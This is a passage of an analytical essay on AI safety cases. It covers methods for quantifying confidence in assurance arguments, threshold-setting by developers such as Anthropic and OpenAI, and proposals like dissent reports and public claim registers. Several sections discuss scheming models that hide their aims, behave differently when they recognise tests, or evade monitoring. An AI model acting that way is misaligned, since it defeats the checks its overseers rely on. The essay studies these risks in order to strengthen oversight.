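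Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers appoint challengers, some from outside the company, to find defeaters. They compare the arrangement to a trial, where each lawyer argues for one side. They describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A member of the review team thought the team had succeeded partly because it had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

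### Choosing the right formula

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, now agree that simple multiplication is usually the wrong way to combine claims. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) replaces it with a method that depends on how the subclaims are related. Reviewers must first agree that the argument is logically sound and that the developer has dealt with every serious defeater. They then estimate the probability of each lowest-level claim given its evidence, and work upwards. At each step they decide how the subclaims are related, combine their probabilities with the matching formula, and multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim.

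One example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Engineers are 95% sure of the claim from testing and 90% sure from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, static analysis should rule out 90% of the possible problems that testing leaves open. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

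The side claim is that the two methods are different enough to count as independent. If the engineers are 90% sure of that, the calculation gives 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diverse evidence adds little when confidence in the side claim is low. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second favourable result should not lower confidence. The calculation in effect treats the evidence as worthless if the side claim is false. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, testing would still justify 95%. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

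The choice of formula can matter more than the estimates that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three subclaims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the three subclaims are related | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are connected | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each step builds on the one before | 76% |
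| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| All rule out the same problems | 90% |
| Each is an independent check on the same claim | 99.7% |

The third row uses two extra estimates, 89% for the second step if the first succeeds and 95% for the third if the first two succeed. From the first row to the last, the doubt about the main claim falls from as much as 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. A developer who wanted a reassuring figure could reduce the stated doubt more by calling the subclaims independent checks than by improving any of the evidence.

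Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. They found that multiplying was right here, because the confidence in each step already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying gives 22% before allowing for delays between steps. But 22% is the chance that every step meets its own deadline, and the main claim could still be true if one step ran late. If detection took two days and revision took three, the company would still have two days for the shutdown.

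Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that once reviewers have a figure for their confidence in the argument, they use it as Ord and colleagues did, to weigh the risk if the argument is sound against the risk if it isn't.

### NASA's counterexamples

Before Bloomfield and Rushby proposed this method, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined the evidence for twelve earlier techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). The techniques' inventors had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed details of those examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible, and found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

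One technique gave a score of 0.80 to an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence about one hazard was very bad, with a score of 0.05, and the total fell only to 0.77. Next they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the total dropped to 0.08.

Another technique started with 85% confidence that engineers had found all the hazards and gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the hazard list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A third technique used a questionnaire that asked whether there was information on the competence of the people who recorded the hazards. Plenty of information about two engineers could earn a high score even if it showed a long record of incompetence.

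Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong, direct evidence that such techniques work, nobody should rely on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They worried that people would trust a precise figure more than it deserved. They suggested three tests. Different assessors should get similar answers from the same argument, different reasonable arguments about the same system should get similar scores, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. They warned that passing the first test is not enough, since a technique that always reports "medium" would pass it. The same warning applies to the consistent answers from the panel of 50 copies.

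Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't affect their method. Reviewers would reject an argument with a very weak claim before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the list of hazards, so in the second example, lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 85% would lower confidence in safety from 89.9% to 76.5%.

The reply deals well with the extreme cases, but reviewers might let a moderately weak claim through. Suppose they are 95% sure about each of 19 equal hazards and 60% sure about one more. The formula for separate shares of the risk gives 93%, so the weak claim is almost as hard to notice as it was with the older techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples, not with the three tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed, and recommend it only as an addition to logical review and the search for defeaters.

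### Would words be safer?

Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American officials understood "fair chance" differently. But before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating claims only as true, false or uncertain. An assessor may rate a claim as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way after a search for counter-evidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, and the methods behind it are sound. If the source has a conflict of interest, another trusted party must verify the evidence. A claim that doesn't meet these conditions is uncertain,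 unless someone can reliably enforce it or detect when it stops being true. If a step's side claim is false or uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain.

They illustrate this with software that looks for cracks in photographs. The software finds as many cracks as human experts looking at the same photographs, but experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person. Nobody has resolved that doubt, so the claim that the software matches a physical inspection is uncertain, however good the test results are. The engineers can see from this doubt which study to do next.

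Hafver and colleagues warn against converting their three ratings into probabilities, because that would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. FEMA P-695, the American method for new earthquake-resistant structures, assigns a fixed amount of uncertainty to each of its own ratings. Without probabilities, Hafver and colleagues' ratings are harder to misuse but less helpful for making a decision. A large AI safety case would almost certainly depend on at least one uncertain claim, so its main claim would be rated uncertain, no matter whether the remaining doubt was trivial or severe. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases.

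### What do AI safety cases leave out?

Neither numbers nor ratings help with a danger that the argument omits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that researchers writing about AI safety cases have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out many of that field's methods. It finds one fault in the template that Barrett and colleagues used, where the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

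More broadly, they object that most of this work tries to justify a model only when it is ready for release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not simply because the planes didn't crash in tests. Engineers normally begin a safety case at the start of development and update it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, record them in a log, assign people to reduce them, and name someone who must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. An AI developer working this way would record, for example, what it did to keep information about weapons out of the training data and why it thought further safeguards were necessary.

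Aviation's record supports this emphasis on hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that its systems met their specifications. The failures came earlier, when people decided what the systems had to guard against. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before the fatal crashes.

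Bloomfield and Rushby accept that established methods are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Developers often don't know where customers will use a model, and they can't trace how it reaches its answers the way engineers can with ordinary software. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a fuller safety case, but its evidence comes from existing research, and they have not tried it on a particular developer's model. Developers have also begun to move in the direction they recommend. In its September guidelines, for example, OpenAI calls for safety documents during training, well before release.

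### Could any company reach very high confidence?

A more pessimistic critic doubts that companies can make a strong enough case for the most dangerous systems, meaning AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work, however they organise the case. The standard the critic has in mind allows a company to create a total existential risk of no more than 0.25% over its lifetime. If companies build such AI within four years, the critic puts their chance of meeting that standard below 20%.

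The main obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. The critic thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence from experiments and from the model's design and behaviour will look favourable. Even then, the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. To get from there to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1, meaning that the evidence is 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't. (The exact ratio is slightly over 12, since the odds have to fall from 3 in 97 to 1 in 399.)

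The company could instead argue that its controls would stop a scheming model from doing harm. But the critic sees about a 40% chance that controls couldn't cut the risk even tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. The company would also have to protect the model from theft by the world's most capable state hackers.

These figures are one person's judgements, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the favourable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 1%, the company would need a further ratio of about 4 to 1. If the evidence brought it down only to 10%, the company would need about 44 to 1. The critic accepts that such estimates are very sensitive to people's prior beliefs, which makes it hard to be confident either that a company has met the standard or that it can't.

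One could also reply that a safety case doesn't need a fixed limit such as 0.25%. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company could show it had done this without proving that the remaining risk was below any particular figure. The principle works less well when the harm is human extinction, because almost no cost would then be grossly disproportionate.

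The critic also expects companies to continue even if they can't make the case, because a pause might last years and they might lose their place among the leaders. The critic would therefore rather researchers worked on general risk analysis and on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. A related complaint is that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. A safety case used this way would record evidence of danger as well as safety, but developers might still go ahead after reading it.

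## Which of these practices would suit AI safety claims?

A company that finds its own safety case alarming can still proceed, because no tribunal hears both sides of a safety argument and issues a ruling that developers must obey. In other fields, an appellate court can order a new trial, and a building official can refuse a permit. Governments can restrict an AI model, but METR can only publish its opinion, and everyone with a veto at OpenAI works for the company.

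The evidence behind AI safety claims is also less stable. A language model may detect a test and change its behaviour, whereas a steel joint bends the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. A legal precedent can last for decades, but new models arrive within months, so developers soon have to use evidence about one model to support claims about another.

Developers hold most of this evidence. Both sides in an appeal work from the same trial record, whereas Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

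Developers have one advantage over judges, engineers and planners. They can rerun a model a thousand times, which no court can do with a trial, and they can search what the model has written. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed.

### Setting the standard of proof before the test

Legislatures and higher courts, not the parties, set the burden of proof before a trial starts, so a prosecutor with a weak case can't ask for a lower one. AI developers set their own standards, but they could still write them down before they see any results.

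OpenAI does part of this. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, staff choose in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That lets OpenAI be stricter than the scores require, but also explain away an inconvenient score.

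The framework is more useful for deciding who should get the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.97, close to the company's threshold of two, but the true figure could have been well above or below it. Anthropic must therefore act as though it has crossed the threshold if it has to rule out a crossing, but it can carry on if critics have to prove one. Who has the burden of proof matters far more than whether the estimate is slightly below two, and a developer can decide this before anyone has measured anything.

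For some dangers, only the developer can sensibly bear the burden of proof. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control, for example, covers models that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. A test can hardly prove that a model has reached this tier, because such a model could pass the test. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

A standard written for one test can remain in force after that test stops being useful. Anthropic's older tests of research ability became too easy to be informative, so a promise to act on those scores would have been useless by 2026. Developers can avoid this by fixing the required probability and the burden of proof while leaving the choice of test open. They should state the probability as a number, since even judges disagree widely about what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means.

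Company lawyers may resist numerical estimates, because "low" is easier to defend in court than "1%". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect an honest estimate published with its reasons.

### Narrow claims and open questions

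Judges can leave a question open because someone with a stake in the answer will probably bring it to court later. Nobody has that role for AI, so a question that a developer leaves open may stay open until the model is obsolete. Each open question therefore needs a deadline and a named person who has to answer it.

Anthropic already does much of the first half of this. Its August report gives a coverage date, names the models it is mainly about, lists four limitations of the misalignment argument and includes a section on what that argument leaves out. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, which gives its claims something like an expiry date.

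Narrow claims can also help a company avoid harder questions about other risks. Anthropic's misalignment argument, for example, leaves out the incidental harm that Zvi Mowshowitz saw in the trouble at OpenAI. Even if a claim about deliberate sabotage were accurate, the next disaster could come from a model that caused harm incidentally while completing a task.

The remedy is to make a separate claim about each excluded danger that could be catastrophic, even if the claim is only that nobody knows. A developer should also say which reason it relies on. If the main reason is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, as METR thought of the July models, the claim should lapse when a more capable model arrives.

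### Publishing the dissent

Federal judges in the United States keep their jobs and salaries whatever they write, and a dissenting judge has read the same record as the majority. Few people who could dissent from an AI safety claim have both that security and that access. Employees can see the evidence but depend on the company for their careers, while outsiders are freer but see less. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report in October, though they expected different terms in future.

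Developers have published criticism before. Bowman and colleagues released Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 with a review by two colleagues and another by METR. METR (2026) kept the original and updated versions of its May review online, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways the updated review anticipated. A dissent can therefore improve the claim it disputes, even though no court enforces it. The dissent report that OpenAI's guidelines require would be most useful to outsiders if they could read its risk estimate beside the official one.

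Publication might make dissenters less frank. An employee who expects a memo to be quoted in a lawsuit may soften it or never write it, and the company would lose a warning it could have acted on. This is a serious drawback, but privacy does not guarantee frankness either. President Ford offered to hear doubts about the swine flu programme privately in his office, but nobody accepted.

If the company assigns someone to dissent, as OpenAI does, writing the dissent is no longer disloyal, and the company can publish it without naming the writer. An assigned dissenter may treat the task as a formality. Asking the dissenter for a probability in each report would help expose this, because readers could see after several reports whether that probability ever differed from the company's.

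### A set penalty for weak evidence

An engineer who has no drawings of a structure multiplies the calculated strength of a column by 0.75. This requires a calculated strength and a rough idea of how much real columns differ from calculations. AI developers have no equivalent of either for misalignment.

Anthropic and OpenAI allow for uncertainty, but not by a fixed amount. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating by one step because it had become less sure of its argument. OpenAI's framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

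A fixed penalty could instead limit how much a clean test result counts. In the earlier example of a training method with a 10% chance of making models severely misaligned, a clean result from tests that catch nine cases in ten lowered the chance to about 1%. But the tests may not work, because the model recognises them or because they miss this kind of fault, and then a clean result is worth nothing. If q is the chance that the tests don't work, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is

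(0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q) / (0.91 × (1 − q) + q)

An industry body could set q according to the quality of the evidence. The values below are only examples.

| Evidence | q | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't tell tests from real use, and outsiders have repeated the tests | 5% | 1.6% |
| The model often recognises tests, but outsiders with full access found nothing | 20% | 3.0% |
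| The model often recognises tests, and outsiders have seen only the developer's report | 40% | 4.9% |

Nobody knows what q should be. The engineers' factors are round numbers too, but engineers have measured many columns, so 0.75 is unlikely to be wildly wrong, whereas 40% might be. The results are therefore no use for predicting how many models will turn out to be misaligned, but they would still give developers a reason to seek better evidence. A company that wanted to publish a figure below 2% would have to let outsiders repeat its tests, just as a building's owner pays for concrete samples to avoid the cost of strengthening a column. Some evidence is too poor for any value of q. FEMA P-695 gives no rating to such evidence for new kinds of building, and AI reviewers should also be able to refuse to rate it.

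### Triggers with prepared responses

Ralph Peck's observational method requires a structure that gives warning before it fails, a measurement that picks up the warning, and enough time to act. AI developers meet these conditions for some dangers. Capabilities mostly show up in tests, and OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. But a model that hides its misalignment may give no more warning than the welds that cracked in the Northridge earthquake, so preset triggers for action can't be the main protection against it.

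Time is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a developer knows that its safeguards would be inadequate for a model scoring 170 on Anthropic's capabilities index, and that better ones would take two months to build. Before Mythos Preview, scores rose by about 2.6 points every two months, so a trigger at 167 would leave enough time. But Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than a model released two months earlier. To allow for another jump like that, the trigger would have to be at 162.

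Several companies already have something like triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are not good enough. When OpenAI accepts a risk, its framework requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. This requirement is close to the question Russell Alexander asked about swine flu in 1976, but it leaves out the second half of his question, what the company would do instead.

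### Who gets to move a threshold?

A trigger is not much use if the company can move it when a model gets close. In August, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz would rather companies acted on thresholds even when a crossing "should not count", because people rushing to release a model will always find a reason not to count it.

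By then Anthropic had reworded two of its thresholds. Mowshowitz found the new wording for automated research harder to parse but acceptable. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help.

Critics object more strongly to the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. When it came out, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei answered Calvin by defending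 the change as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei has a point, because a company that could never revise its thresholds would be stuck with mistakes like the one METR criticised in May, when Anthropic was asking only about full automation of research. Mowshowitz accepts that a ban on loosening rules would lead companies to write only weak ones. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made sensible decisions about what to release, and expects them to hold back an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold.

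Replacing a bad threshold months before any model approaches it is ordinary maintenance. But a developer that rewrites a threshold while a model is waiting for release is in much the same position as the contractor at Singapore's Nicoll Highway, who recalculated the limits after the walls had already moved past them. The old threshold should therefore continue to apply to every model already in training, and the new one should start with the next model. When the Supreme Court overrules a precedent, it at least has to do so openly and consider who relied on it. A company that changes a threshold should likewise publish both versions, explain the change, and show how its current models score on each.

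OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material change to its framework within 30 days of the change. That would provide a good record for later review, but it would not stop OpenAI from changing the framework so that a particular model passes.

Under this rule, a company would sometimes have to pause over a crossing that turned out to be harmless, and a less careful competitor might gain from the delay. Mowshowitz thinks companies should accept some real disadvantages like these. The complaint is stronger than the defence whenever a crossing is close, because the people asking to move the threshold are the ones it is about to constrain.

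### Several scenarios instead of one

Pandemic planners can choose a useful range of scenarios because they know the main ways diseases spread. AI developers have far fewer past emergencies to learn from, but they already consider more than one danger. Anthropic considers its eight pathways, and OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, manipulation, and loss of control.

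A longer list is not necessarily a wider one. British planners had scenarios for both influenza and a small outbreak of a new disease, and Covid-19 fell between them. Developers should choose scenarios that require different preparations:

- A model breaks into outside systems while trying to finish its task. The company needs isolated networks and a quick way to stop the model.
- A model quietly does poor safety research. Stopping it quickly won't help, so people need to have repeated some of its work independently.
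- A safeguard is switched off and nobody knows. Someone has to keep attacking the safeguards to check that they respond.
- A thief copies the model. The company needs a plan for a model it can no longer switch off.

Mowshowitz's objection to the eight pathways would apply to this list too. A developer that prepares for scenarios it chose itself learns little about how it would handle a surprise. Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by testing a model on examples it has not trained on. Developers could similarly ask outsiders to write a new scenario every year, after the defences are in place, and then rehearse it without advance notice. The outsiders will miss some dangers too, but the developer would at least find out how it copes with a problem it did not choose.

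### A public register of claims and outcomes

American lawyers who judged their own results from memory overcounted their successes, and AI developers could easily do the same. A register of AI safety claims would guard against this. It would record each claim word for word, with its probability and date, and someone outside the company would later add the outcome.

The closest thing so far to a register of AI safety claims is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but it collects incidents and hazards rather than claims. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) shows why a register should quote companies exactly. According to its AI-written summary, Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of greater concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger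 "Model 2"* (2026) also reports no plan to release the model, but Mowshowitz listed several plausible reasons for that, including that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work.

Cotra's argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) counts against starting a register now. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather outside investigators first produced much more evidence and published enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. If she is right, a register would fill up with statements like "the risk is low" that no event could contradict.

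She is right about catastrophes, and entries about them would stay open for years. But companies can already make precise claims about safeguards. "Our classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons on every platform" would have been a clear claim, and it would have been false for eleven months. A register would also show how many such claims there are, and without that total, Anthropic's two known lapses are hard to interpret. To stop companies from registering only the easy claims, the rules could require an entry for every safeguard that a risk report relies on. Cotra's proposal would also help, because outsiders need published evidence to mark an entry true or false.

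### What state laws will put on record

New state laws will add to the public record, though not in this form. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply, covers dangers such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law exempts those reports from public disclosure, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

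New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

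None of these duties requires anyone to put a probability on a claim or report later whether it held up. A researcher could use the published frameworks to see what a company promised and when it changed those promises, but would have to find the outcomes elsewhere. An anonymised summary could show that incidents were becoming more common, but not whose assurances had failed. The Illinois audits could fill part of this gap if auditors checked the previous year's claims as well as current procedures.

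The record may be thinnest for the most capable models. OpenAI's framework in some cases covers models used only inside the company, but Calvin complains that the document Anthropic wrote to comply with these laws has no binding provisions on internal use. Model 2 was an internal model. The laws may not last, either. Calvin reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

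### What developers shouldn't copy

Judges have an excuse for sounding surer than they are, because lower courts have to apply what they write. A company writing a risk report doesn't have that excuse, because nobody has to apply the report. Readers use it to decide how far to trust a model, so every doubt the company leaves out makes it less useful to them.

Deferring to early rulings would be worse. Lower courts follow old decisions partly so that people can plan around stable rules, which can be worth having even if they are slightly wrong. AI companies have no such reason to defer to the first published safety argument, which was about a weaker model. If five companies copied its structure, their agreement would look like a consensus but provide little more evidence than the original argument.

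Building-code writers could reasonably base their reliability targets for floors on accepted designs, because floors are in use every day. An AI developer would have less reason to set its target at the level of risk implied by models already released. None has caused a catastrophe, but most were too weak to cause one, so their record, like that of a tower that has never been through an earthquake, is little evidence of what risk is acceptable.

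AI developers are particularly drawn to a single worst case, because a model that escapes and seizes power is easy to describe and horrifying. A company that prepared only for that case would watch for dramatic escapes, but most of the failures Anthropic has disclosed were more mundane, such as filters that were not running and test networks that someone had left connected.

### One claim rewritten

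Claim 3 of Anthropic's August report is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The table shows how a developer could rewrite it for Mythos 5 using the practices above. The probabilities, deadlines and triggers are invented, and Anthropic has not made or endorsed the rewritten claim.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 15 July 2026, there was about a 5% chance that Mythos 5 had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. The plausible range is 2% to 10%. |
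| Standard, fixed before testing | "Very unlikely" means that the whole range is below 5%. This claim does not qualify, so the rating is "unlikely". |
| Scope | Misalignment that affects many kinds of input and could contribute to any of the eight pathways. The claim excludes narrower misalignment, deliberate tampering, accidental harm and Model 2. It expires on 15 January 2027. |
| Precedent | The company trained earlier Claude models in similar ways and found no such misalignment. |
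| Differences from the precedent | Mythos 5 is more capable and may be better at recognising tests. In one test, Mythos Preview's written reasoning was a much poorer guide to its actions than Opus 4.6's. The company also made several training errors whose effects it does not yet know. |
| Penalty for weak evidence | Models recognise many of the tests, and outside reviewers have seen only the company's report. The calculation therefore assumes a 40% chance that clean results mean nothing. |
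| Reserved questions | Would Mythos 5 behave differently if it were certain that nobody was testing it? Did repeated training on transcripts of models faking good behaviour affect its test results? The head of alignment must publish answers by 1 October. |
| Dissent | The chance is about 8%. A misaligned model has more reason than other models to behave well in a test it recognises, so even working tests would catch only three in ten. |
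| First trigger | Mythos 5 acts harmfully more than twice as often in tests rewritten to look like real use. Response: it stops doing safety research within a day, and people check the research it has already done. |
| Second trigger | A later model scores at least 3 points higher on the capabilities index, or 10 points higher on the test of substituting for researchers. Response: the company may not cite this claim as a precedent, and the new model stays in isolated testing until it has had its own assessment. |

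The 5% comes from the formula for the penalty, starting from a 10% chance of misalignment before testing. That starting figure is the least certain number in the claim. Starting from 5% or 20% instead would give 2.4% or 10.3%, which is where the range comes from. If outside reviewers had full access and found nothing, the top of the range would fall to 6.5%, still too high for "very unlikely". The company could use that phrase only with the best evidence in the earlier table, which would lower the top to 3.5%.

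The dissent adapts an argument by Mowshowitz, who thinks that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned. With the same formula and penalty, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 30% raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to 8%. So the company and its critic disagree about how well the tests work, and the tests rewritten to look like real use could help settle the question. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a related worry in its own review of the August report, that developers who know what they will measure may end up training for it.

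The claim leaves out Model 2 because of the second trigger, although Anthropic's original claim covered both models. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the capabilities index but 12.5 points higher on the test of substituting for researchers, so it would need its own claim. The first trigger is less dependable because it works only if the model doesn't recognize the rewritten tests as tests. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it even slightly suspected a test would set off neither trigger.
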